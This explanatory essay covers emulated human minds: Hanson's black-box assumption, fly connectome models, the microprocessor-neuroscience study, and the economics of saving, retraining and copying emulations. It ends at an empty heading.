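# Editing, merging and retraining emulated minds

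## What an emulated mind is and what the black-box assumption says

An emulated mind, or emulation, is software that reproduces the signalling of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. The idea interests economists and neuroscientists because it seems to offer human-level software without a theory of how thought works. Engineers would copy a brain piece by piece, without having to learn how the pieces together produce a memory, a skill or a motive. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls these minds "ems" and has written a book about the society they would form.

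His scenario assumes that people could run an emulated mind, copy it and slightly adjust it, but could not usefully reorganise, split or merge it, because nobody would understand its inner organisation. Much depends on this black-box assumption, including how the owner of such a mind could give it a new skill.

### Moving a mind to new hardware

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting, which means moving software to a different computer. He later explained the comparison to the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. A programmer who wants an old program on a new machine can watch the program, guess how it works and write a replacement, or write an emulator, which makes the new machine imitate the old one so that the old program runs unchanged. The emulator's author must know the old machine thoroughly but doesn't need to know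 anything about the program. In a brain, the machine is the way single cells and synapses respond to signals, and the program is whatever evolution and a lifetime of experience have built out of them.

Researchers would first find a model for each kind of small unit, such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells. Given the unit's internal state and incoming signals, the model must produce its next state and outgoing signals. Researchers would then take apart a real brain and record every unit, its state and its connections. Finally, they would connect the unit models in software in the same pattern and run them together. Hanson argues that good enough unit models should exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances, so small errors in the parts should not ruin the emulation. He grants that such models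 may be hard to find, and he expects near misses in which minds go mad because the model gets something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition that separates emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them because it has the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. It would also have the person's unwritten know-how, which the language model would mostly lack.

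### Copies, saved states and speed

A mind in this form is a very large set of numbers, which computers can store and copy exactly. A saved state is a complete record of the mind at one moment, and an operator can start any number of identical copies from it. The copies begin to diverge at once because their experiences differ. Some might exist for a single task and then end or retire; Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls these "spurs". He reckons that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time (time as the mind experiences it). Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, estimates in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that even a very simple human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A full saved state would presumably be about that size.

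An operator could also choose how fast the mind runs. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar day holds about 2.7 subjective years. Hanson claims that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson (2012), in his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, called this a reasonable assumption for speeds up to ten million times human. His 2016 book gives a range of at least a factor of a million above and below human speed.

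If an hour at human speed costs *c*, then *t* hours at *s* times human speed cost *c* × *s* × *t* and contain *s* × *t* subjective hours, so a subjective hour costs *c* at any speed. A year of study at 1,000 times human speed would take less than nine hours, and the computing would cost no more than for the same year at human speed.

It is uncertain whether an emulation's speed would rise in proportion to its hardware. Schons describes the largest attempt so far, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University of 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of biological speed, slowed mainly by message traffic between the chips. When communication is the limit, doubling the number of chips does not double the speed. Hanson assumes highly parallel hardware specialised for emulation, which might ease the problem, but the proportionality is a forecast about machines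 that nobody has built. Saving and copying emulations does not depend on that forecast.

### The assumption and its time limit

The 1994 essay essentially makes the black-box assumption without using that name. In its scenario, researchers have good models of small brain units "while still ignorant about larger brain organization", so people remain much the same on the inside. The essay allows for crude changes, such as the equivalent of psychoactive drugs. An experimenter could also try one change, return to the identical starting state and try another, which is impossible with a living patient.

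Hanson gives his fullest account of what he rules out in a 2012 talk. He says nobody can combine parts from different emulations, merge two copies that have diverged, or cut out a single ability, such as music, and use it alone. An emulation is "a big opaque black box", to be used whole or not at all. *The Age of Em* again allows small adjustments. In Hanson's summary of the book, emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". That set could still be large, since he assumes 1,000 useful tweaks and 1,000 scanned people when estimating when wages would fall to near the cost of hardware. He also thinks emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity, so the box is not completely opaque.

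The black-box assumption rules out mixing parts of minds, merging copies that have diverged, and extracting a single ability. It still allows running, copying, saving and teaching a mind, along with some adjustments that don't require knowing how the mind works inside.

The black-box assumption is also meant to hold only for a limited period. In 2012 Hanson introduced it to simplify his analysis, said that he was describing an early era, and added that other things might become possible afterwards. In the 1994 essay, that era ends when either somebody builds human-level artificial intelligence at a competitive hardware cost, or people learn enough about the brain's high-level organisation to change it substantially, "perhaps merging distinct copies or splitting off 'partials' of minds". A successful merger would therefore mark the end of the period Hanson set out to describe, not refute him,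 and the disagreement is over how long that period could last.

Extrapolating from earlier economic eras, *The Age of Em* suggests that the age of emulations will last a year or two of calendar time. But the typical emulation in the book runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience one or two thousand years in that period, and some emulations could spend that time studying brains. Hanson's reason for assuming that emulated minds are opaque is that complex brains remain poorly understood, which would have to stay true the whole time.

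### Four ways to change a skill

For a human mind, training from scratch means a childhood and an education. Hanson expects that early technology could not build a baby's brain or model its development correctly, so each emulation would start as a scanned person who already has skills. Changing those skills without starting over can mean four things. An example is an emulated contract lawyer, borrowed from the 1994 essay, whose owner now wants patent work.

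1. The owner starts a copy from a saved state and has her study patent law, then saves the result and copies that. This is further training from a saved state. The skill enters through experience, as it does in any student, and nobody needs to know where it ends up.
2. The owner changes a global setting, an adjustment that acts on the whole mind at once as a drug does. She may concentrate for longer or learn faster. No such setting contains any patent law.
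3. The owner makes a local edit, altering chosen connections so as to add, remove or change one memory, fact or skill and leave the rest alone. Somebody must first find out which connections to alter, and what else they do.
4. The owner merges or recombines. One copy has spent five years on patents and another five years on tax, and the owner wants a single lawyer with both. Or the owner wants only the part of her that reads contracts, or wants to join that part to somebody else's mind.

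The black-box assumption does not restrict further training. The tweaks Hanson allows seem to be mostly changes to global settings, and he explicitly excludes merging and recombining. Whether he would allow local edits is unclear, since he does not list them. A small enough edit might count as a tweak, but reliably adding one chosen skill to a mind requires the kind of knowledge he assumes is missing.

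### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

The technology is far from any of this. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, no research group had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The best recordings covered about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Complete connectomes (maps of a nervous system's neurons and their connections) existed only for small animals such as that worm and the fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Models of whole fly brains reproduced some circuits for feeding and grooming, but no model of any animal scored well on all ten dimensions the report rated. Schons offers the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a first human emulation, with an error of 20 to 50 years.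 He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Generic emulations would not serve Hanson's purposes, which require a particular person with particular skills.

The newest results come from the fruit fly. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. A month later, a preprint by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested Hanson's recipe more or less directly. The team turned a female fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 model neurons without training it. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire"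 unit, which adds up its input, slowly loses charge, and fires and resets when the charge crosses a threshold. The team left every parameter at its value from an earlier published brain model. One fixed rule turns smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and another turns the firing of leg motor neurons into steps of a simulated body.

This fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources placed behind obstacles in nine arenas. A control network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had its partners shuffled, reached 18 per cent. Much of the behaviour therefore depends on the wiring. The team did not have to work out how the wiring produces that behaviour in order to run the fly, which so far favours Hanson.

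In the same study, only seven of 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour passed the test the team had written in advance. Others needed something that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as a direct electrical connection between two cells or a background of ongoing activity. In the part of the brain that handles smells, the unadjusted network activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode an odour, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. Minnick and colleagues brought the figure into the natural range by multiplying the output of one class of neuron by 0.15. They could do this because biologists had already measured a fly's odour code. After this correction, weakening the output synapses of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, changed the response to a particular odour from approach to avoidance. Porting without understanding works to the extent that the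 unit models are right. Where they were wrong, the team relied on knowledge of what the larger circuit does.

A better-known claim, from the San Francisco company Eon Systems, deserves less weight. In March 2026 Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and showed a virtual one walking, grooming and eating. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a combination of existing brain and body models. Controllers previously trained to imitate real flies move the legs, a few neurons steer those controllers through mappings the team chose by hand, and learning and hormonal change are largely missing. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that within weeks a University of Washington group had trained a link between a worm's connectome and a virtual fly body that made the body walk,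 so realistic walking doesn't prove that the brain model is realistic. Eon's head of engineering conceded to The Transmitter that the virtual fly is not a full copy of a fly. The company still had no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by mid-October, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Eon nonetheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Schons's optimistic guess for a convincing mouse emulation is some time in the 2030s, at a cost of about a billion dollars.

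### Artificial neural networks as a stand-in

There are no emulated people to experiment on, so most of the evidence about changing learned systems has to come from artificial neural networks, the only ones that people already copy, save and edit at scale. Such a network consists of simple units that each multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable strengths, called weights, add up the results, and pass on a number. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit, and the weights then hold whatever the network has learned. Engineers save them as a file, start copies from it, and continue training on a narrower task, which they call fine-tuning. Nobody writes the weights by hand and their meaning is mostly obscure, so developers are in roughly the same position with a large network as Hanson's owners would be with an emulation. By Schons's count, the largest AI models of late 2025 had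 about a trillion parameters, about as many as a modest model of a mouse brain would need, and a human brain would need about a thousand times more.

Four differences limit the comparison between the network and an emulated brain. On the whole, they make the network easier to change, so a method that fails on networks is unlikely to work in an emulated brain, and even one that works on networks may fail there.

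The first is the gradient, which lists how much a network's error *L* would change if each weight *w* rose slightly, written ∂*L*/∂*w*. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights together by a small step, *w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the step size. This list isn't available for a living brain, but it might be for an emulation, which is software. Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer brain-modelling tools can compute gradients and that researchers use them to fit models. For a neuron that either fires or stays silent, though, most tiny changes have no effect on its output and a few make it jump, so the calculation needs a smoothed approximation. Someone would also have to define an error measure for whatever the emulation is being trained to do, such as practise patent law well.

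A network's weights also stay fixed in ordinary use, so a thousand copies of a language model are still identical after a year of work. An emulated brain would keep learning, because a brain that stopped learning could not form lasting memories. Its copies would diverge from the first hour, which would make them harder to merge, and after an edit to one part of the brain, the rest would keep changing.

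Brains and artificial networks also differ in architecture. A typical artificial network repeats one layer design many times, with one kind of unit. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the preprint of the male fly map, reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, or about 14 neurons per type. Methods that treat all units alike therefore suit the artificial network better. But a brain's cell types and distinct regions can also help guide edits by serving as landmarks, which a language model doesn't come with. Minnick's team knew which synapses to weaken because fly biologists had long since traced learning about smells to the mushroom body.

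Last, most networks have no body. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes realistic models of behaviour as a neural controller and a biomechanical hull. Hanson thought in 1994 that an upload without some connection to the world would probably go crazy. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds a fly's wiring into the controller of a simulated body. Still, the body affects the result. When Minnick and colleagues replayed their successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2 per cent of the odour sources.

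## Why a copied brain might be hard to redesign, and why it might not

Hanson's case for the black-box assumption rests on a comparison with old software.

### The tangled-code argument

Programmers write source code, which has named functions and sometimes comments that explain them. A compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out, and discards the names and comments. Programmers call a program "spaghetti" when so many of its parts depend on one another that a change to one breaks several others. Anyone who has the object code of such a program can run it and copy it perfectly, but rearranging it is far harder.

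Hanson has spread his argument over books, interviews and mailing-list posts. It has three premises:

1. People can emulate a brain from models of its small units and a record of how they connect, without knowing how the whole is organised.
2. A human brain resembles spaghetti object code, because evolution and learning built it up and left no documentation.
3. Large systems of this sort resist reorganisation, even by experts who can inspect every instruction.

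If all three hold, emulations could exist for a long time before anybody can take them apart and put them together differently.

Hanson has worked out the first premise in the most detail. The physicist Richard Jones had objected that a brain has no clean "digital abstraction layer" because nobody designed one, and that its basic unit of information processing is the molecule. Hanson replies in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that a signal processor works only if its signals are mostly insulated from everything else going on in the material, so an emulator needs to model only the few physical quantities that carry the signals. His example is the artificial ear, used by 200,000 people, which does the ear's job without simulating its tissue.

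This answer is in slight tension with the second premise. Against Jones, Hanson insists that evolution does use modularity and abstraction, and he cites organs as an example. But when he defends the comparison with spaghetti code, he insists that nobody knows the brain to be more modular than ordinary software. He can hold both views if brains are orderly at the level of cells and signals but tangled above it. There is some reason to expect this, because a neuron would be useless if stray chemistry drowned out its signals, while a brain could work well even if it stored patent law and tax law in the same connections. This shows only that the higher levels may be tangled. How tangled they are is an empirical question, which Hanson argued about at length in 2016.

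### The exchange with Smigrodzki

Rafal Smigrodzki (2016) disputed the comparison with software in *sciam blog article*, a thread on the extropy-chat mailing list. Hanson had written that even 100 megabytes of tangled object code could take an awfully long time to figure out. Smigrodzki conceded that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled, and that genes fix them in detail. But he thought the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, was highly modular and most likely ran one fairly uniform learning algorithm, so most of the complexity of an adult's cortex would come from learning. He compared it to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose learning algorithm takes far less space to write down than the player it produces after millions of games.

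Hanson replied that a small complicated part can still delay the whole redesign, because finding a substitute for it may take a long time. Smigrodzki accepted this but thought it didn't matter for intelligence, since the complicated parts mostly deal with things like the gut. That answer works for someone designing an artificial intelligence, who can leave the brainstem out, but the owner of an emulation would have to keep it. She could perhaps leave it unchanged and modify only the cortex, if the boundary between them is clean enough.

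Smigrodzki cited brain imaging, genetics, comparisons between primates and, above all, injuries as evidence that the cortex is responsible for intelligence. Damage to one part of the cortex can remove the ability to do arithmetic, speak or recognize objects while sparing many other abilities. He also said that adults who suffer large injuries to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, have trouble with thinking in general, but that people born without one show no significant impairment. He concluded that the cortex can manage alone. The adult injuries seem more relevant to emulation, because each emulation would start as a scan of an adult, and an adult brain may have come to depend on a part that a developing brain can do without.

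The argument resumed in June, over whether an emulated mind could escape ageing by keeping its important memories and attitudes and discarding the rest. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asked Smigrodzki to imagine dozens of decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs and have no source code. Abstracting a generic financial system from them would be very hard, and he thought abstracting a generic brain from human brains would be hard in the same way.

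Smigrodzki had several objections. Human brains differ only slightly from one another, while programs come in many languages and structures. A program has at best its author's comments, but whole sciences describe the brain and will have advanced a great deal by the time anyone can emulate one. Most important, brains organise themselves, with a small set of principles acting on local input to produce the detail. An engineer who knew those principles could build a generic brain without deciphering anybody's memories.

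Hanson answered that some software learns too, and that the problem would be the same if the dozens of old programs did statistics instead of finance. He also said Smigrodzki was assuming, without knowing, that brains are more modular than typical software, that a few principles are enough without masses of implementation detail, and that the brain's many parts all use the same "language".

Smigrodzki then cited existing brain-machine interfaces, which can move a limb using a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software, bypassing the cerebellum, the spinal cord and some other structures. He argued that if such crude equipment can replace so much tissue, the brain must divide into useful parts, and that people with access to every cell of an emulation could find many more. Hanson replied that this one case doesn't make the brain any more modular than most software, and that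 the larger claim "sounds like wishful thinking".

Hanson seems right about the interface. It replaces machinery between the intention to move and the muscle, where signals are leaving the brain and researchers can compare them with a visible movement. In his reply to Jones, he had counted the brain's links to eyes, ears, arms and legs among the parts that engineers have already emulated. A lawyer's knowledge of patent law is far from the brain's inputs and outputs. To replace it, an engineer would have to find where it begins and ends and what signals it exchanges with the rest of the brain, without a visible movement to compare them with.

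Smigrodzki's claim about a few principles has better support. The Less Wrong essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* collects evidence for it, including an experiment from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. That cortex developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal ferrets. If the cortex does run on one learning rule, someone who knows the rule can build a new cortex and educate it from the beginning. But to change the lawyer, they must know how decades of learning have shaped her particular brain. Similarly, knowing AlphaGo's short learning algorithm isn't enough to work out which of its numbers hold a given opening. So this part of Smigrodzki's case supports building artificial intelligence more than it supports redesigning a person. The essay also notes that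 anatomists find the same regions of cortex in nearly the same places in everybody, so a map of one emulation would help with the next one, at least down to the level of regions.

### The argument from access

In the March thread Smigrodzki also made a stronger argument against Hanson, because it accepts that brains are hard to understand and offers a reason. He had spent a few years on a failed search for genes that wire up part of the brain. Each round of such work, in which a laboratory alters a mouse and measures the effects, takes between six months and a couple of years. A programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. He put the difference in time and cost at four orders of magnitude, though on his own figures the difference in time alone is a factor of 50,000 to 200,000. He was pessimistic about neuroscience, "at least until we can upload neuronal circuits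 into computers" and experiment on them there. Emulations would make such experiments possible, so if brains are opaque mainly because experiments on them are slow, they should start to become easier to understand as soon as emulations exist.

Besides speed, an emulation gives an experimenter more control than a living brain does. In a living brain, she can record from only some of the cells, can rarely silence exactly the ones she wants, and can never repeat a trial from the same starting state, because the animal has changed since the last one. In an emulation, she can read every state, silence any unit, and restart from the same saved state as often as she likes. If she also repeats the same random events and changes only one thing, any difference between two runs is an effect of that change.

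Suppose an experimenter silences each of an emulated human brain's 86 billion neurons in turn and tests the emulation for one minute each time. The tests would take about 164,000 subjective years, but 1,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed could finish them in about two months. Silencing every pair of neurons would take the same 1,000 copies about seven billion years. Pairs matter because, in a tangled system, what one part does depends on the state of the others. The experimenter would therefore need good guesses about which combinations to try, and it isn't obvious that complete data would supply them.

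### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, looked for such insight in a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulation that runs the original games. They built the simulation from a wiring diagram and a model of a transistor, which roughly matches Hanson's first premise.

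Jonas and Kording treated the loading of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains, except that they could see everything. The simulation yields about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, with the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Most of the methods found something:

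| Method | What it found | How the chip really works |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | All transistors are of one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that respond strongly to brightness | None of the five examples shown has a direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differ by region, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
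| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | A link from the decoder to the status bits, and none from the accumulator to the registers in *Pitfall* | The first link is real, but the accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

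They also used their full access in the most direct way, by disabling the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Those 385 belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be wrong to call some of them *Donkey Kong* transistors.

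None of the methods recovered what an electrical engineering student learns about such a chip, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in a few registers, and moves to the next. One test of understanding, which Jonas and Kording take from an earlier essay on molecular biology, is whether somebody could fix a broken system or replace part of it with an artificial one. An owner who wanted to redesign an emulation would have to pass at least that test.

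Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they say most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of part, no randomness and far fewer modules. One limitation of their study supports the access argument. They chose not to run small custom programs on the chip, because neuroscientists have no equivalent for a brain. They say disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single sum at every step. An emulated person comes closer to allowing that kind of test. An experimenter could ask her to add two numbers, restore her to the same starting state, ask her to repeat the numbers without adding them, and compare the runs. Both runs would involve attention, hearing and speech, so much of their contribution should cancel out.

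So the chip study counts against the simplest version of the access argument, that complete data make a system transparent. It is weaker evidence about what a patient experimenter could do by choosing each test based on the results of the last. The blog post *Reconstructing a brain* (2015) quotes the team behind a 2015 reconstruction of brain tissue, who had reached a similar view about data. They write that a fuller description of a complex system doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand, and that more kinds of neuron interact in each tiny piece of cortex than many whole animals have.

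### What a fly brain model got right

A fruit fly's brain is a better test than a chip because it evolved. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of all 127,400 neurons in a map of the female fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier model with 20,089 neurons.

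Each model neuron has a voltage *v* and an input *g* that obey two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

The voltage drifts towards a resting value of −52 millivolts plus the input *g*, with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. The input fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each neuron that receives its signal then gets a jump in *g* of 0.275 millivolts per connecting synapse, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The team inferred whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory from predictions of its chemical transmitter. They took the other constants from earlier work, so the 0.275 was the only number they were free to choose.

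The team concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. Then, much as the argument says an emulation's owner would, they stimulated the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time to see which could make MN9 fire, and silenced them one at a time to see which were necessary for it to fire. This produced a list of 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can start feeding, 14 of which were also necessary.

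Shiu and colleagues could check such predictions in living flies by using light to switch chosen cell types on or off. For ten cell types that earlier experiments had tied to feeding, the model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight drive MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for feeding on sugar, and the model identified three of those by the team's criterion. For water, the team silenced eleven cell types. The model was right about five of the six it had predicted were necessary and four of the five it had predicted were unnecessary. The model also contradicted other researchers' suggestion that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model these neurons suppressed MN9, and when the team switched them on in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less.

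Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent held. However, 106 of them come from a single screen, in which the team switched on one cell type at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model was right about 101 of the 106, but most cell types don't move the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been right about 92. The model found ten of the 14 cell types that do move it, with one false alarm, which is stronger evidence of its accuracy. Outside the screen, 84 per cent of the predictions held.

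This is a much better result than Jonas and Kording got from the chip, even though the fly model was far cruder than their exact simulation. One reason is that Shiu and colleagues chose to study feeding, for which biologists had already identified the taste neurons that trigger it and the motor neurons that carry it out, and had run years of experiments that the model could be checked against. Fly neurons are also easier to tell apart. Knowing a fly neuron's type greatly narrows down which cell it is, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types, with tens or hundreds of millions of neurons of each.

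The results on taste also give a first idea of how tangled a real brain is. At strengths that drove MN9 equally hard, sugar activated 377 neurons in the model and water activated 391, with 250 in common. Sugar and bitter tastes shared only two. Somebody could therefore probably remove the response to bitter without affecting the response to sugar, but to remove the response to water and keep the one to sugar, they would have to work around the 250 shared neurons. Some pairs of functions in the fly's brain overlap heavily and others barely do, and only experiment could show which are which.

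### Embodied flies in 2026

This is also the brain model inside the virtual fly that Eon Systems announced in March 2026, and the paper's first author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The Decoder noted at the time that the company had published code for the brain model but not for the new link between brain and body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* credited the model with predicting "the motor behavior of the simulated fly" with 95 per cent accuracy, but the 2024 tests involved no simulated fly. The figure matches the paper's screen of 106 cell types in living flies, which is its most flattering but least informative result.

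The link to the body matters because the map behind the model cuts short the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the legs. This is one reason Shiu and colleagues preferred to study feeding. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), Eon reads the firing of a few descending neurons and turns it into steering and forward speed, while MN9 extends the proboscis. A separate vision model supplies the activity of the visual neurons. Eon leaves walking to controllers trained in advance, so Digitaltoo's conclusion that the body moves without anybody telling it what to do step by step doesn't hold for walking. Feeding is the best-supported behaviour, since the map contains the whole path from taste to MN9.

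The male fly's map, which does include the nerve cord, prompted many demonstrations in September. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that software engineers immediately had it running the video game *Doom*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". He looked for the source code of such projects and found that most of those he could check don't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, for instance, had been trained so heavily on one track that it makes little use of what it sees.

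Running a fly brain model, however, has become cheap. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a hobby project that runs the whole male map, with the constants from the 2024 model, at 1.46 times real time on a gaming graphics card. Anyone with such a card can now do to this model what Smigrodzki wanted to do to an uploaded circuit, but it still takes a laboratory to check in living flies whether what they learn is true.

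### The route to emulation

An experimenter with complete access can establish which parts a behaviour depends on, at least one part at a time. That doesn't automatically give her a description in terms of something equivalent to the chip's registers and adders, which would make a useful change easy to state. How much of that description people would already have when the first emulation runs depends partly on how they build it.

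The discussion questions in *Superintelligence 18* describe two routes to emulating a brain. One copies low-level function and needs little understanding of how the brain computes, as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described in 2008. The other relies heavily on advanced cognitive neuroscience, as Ken Hayworth has described. Hanson's first premise assumes the low-level route. If Hayworth's route is the one that works, the builders will understand much of the brain's organisation before they begin, and the black-box assumption will be weak from the start.

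Copying a brain's low-level details may still produce some knowledge of how it works. Shiu's team found that a cell type called Usnea matters for feeding in real flies but not in their model. They suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, slower chemical messengers that the model leaves out. Disabling a gene needed to make such messengers had the same effect as silencing the cell. People debugging a human emulation would presumably have to learn what many of its circuits do to tell which had gone wrong.

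They might also skip that work by letting software adjust the unknown numbers until the emulation behaves properly. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to upload people before 2040, one participant fears endless parameter-fiddling, in which very good fits hide bad models. An emulation made this way might pass for the original person while working differently inside. Its owner could still read every state and rerun every moment, but neuroscientists' knowledge of real brains would no longer be a reliable guide to it, and it could be harder to understand than a faithful copy.

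## Changing skills by saving, training and copying

An owner who relies on further training would benefit from starting with the saved state of a capable generalist, an adult who learns quickly and has not yet specialised far. If the owner trains one copy as a patent lawyer, duplicates her and then wants tax lawyers, the owner can train another copy from the same saved state. The new copy starts at the same age as the first did, and has no patent training that could interfere with the new training. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave the example of training one emulation to be a good lawyer and then making a billion copies.

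In a comment on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Karl Hallowell suggested something similar for designs in general. If a car must sometimes become a truck and sometimes a racing car, engineers can keep the ordinary car as a base state and return to it before each conversion. They need a direct route from truck to racing car only if many people want that change. For emulations, the direct route would be to retrain the patent lawyer in tax, which makes sense if the two fields have a lot in common.

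Early owners might not have a generalist to start from. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to come from people at the peak of their careers. He expects scans of young people, who learn better, to come later.

### What training adds to the cost of work

Let *c* be the cost of running an emulation for one subjective year. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, *c* is the same at any speed. Training one copy for *T* years costs *cT*. If *N* copies of the result then work for *L* years each, the work costs *cNL* and the owner gets *NL* years of it. The cost per subjective year of work is therefore

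*c*(*T* + *NL*) / (*NL*) = *c*(1 + *T*/(*NL*))

For a working life of 20 years, this gives:

| Training | Cost per year of work, one copy | Cost per year of work, 10,000 copies | Calendar time to train at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (retraining an adult) | 1.25*c* | 1.000025*c* | about 1.8 days |
| 25 years (from childhood) | 2.25*c* | 1.000125*c* | about 9 days |

If the owner needs only one worker, training accounts for a fifth of the total cost of a retrained adult and more than half the cost of someone raised from childhood. With 10,000 copies, a whole childhood and education add one part in 8,000 to the cost of each. So in a common trade, even starting over from childhood to change a skill would add almost nothing to the cost per worker.

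The formula leaves out teachers, materials and storage. A full-time private tutor running at the same speed would double the cost of training, but this hardly matters when thousands of copies share it. The formula also assumes all the copies find work for 20 years. If demand for patent lawyers collapsed after two years, the cost of training per year of work would be ten times as high, but for 10,000 retrained adults that is still one part in 4,000.

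### Picking the best trainee

Hanson says that owners would want workers whose productivity varies little but trainees whose productivity varies a lot, because the owner copies only the best trainee. A failure wastes one training, while an exceptional success is repeated in every copy.

If *K* copies train and the owner keeps the best, the cost per year of work becomes *c*(1 + *KT*/(*NL*)). With 100 trainees, five years of training and 10,000 copies working 20 years each, training adds 0.25 per cent to the cost. If the trainees' productivity follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Even if the standard deviation is only 1 per cent of the mean, the best trainee will be about 2.5 per cent more productive than the average one, a gain about ten times the added cost. The gain would be smaller if an unreliable exam sometimes led the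 owner to pick the wrong trainee.

The trainees all start from the same saved state, so they will differ only as much as their experiences do. An owner who wants variety would have to give them different teachers, different cases and perhaps different theories of what a patent lawyer should learn first. The owner must be able to recognise a good patent lawyer but needn't know what makes her good. The owner must also decide what happens to the other 99 trainees, each of whom has lived for five years since being copied. Hanson points out that retirement at a slow speed is very cheap.

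### Copying whole teams

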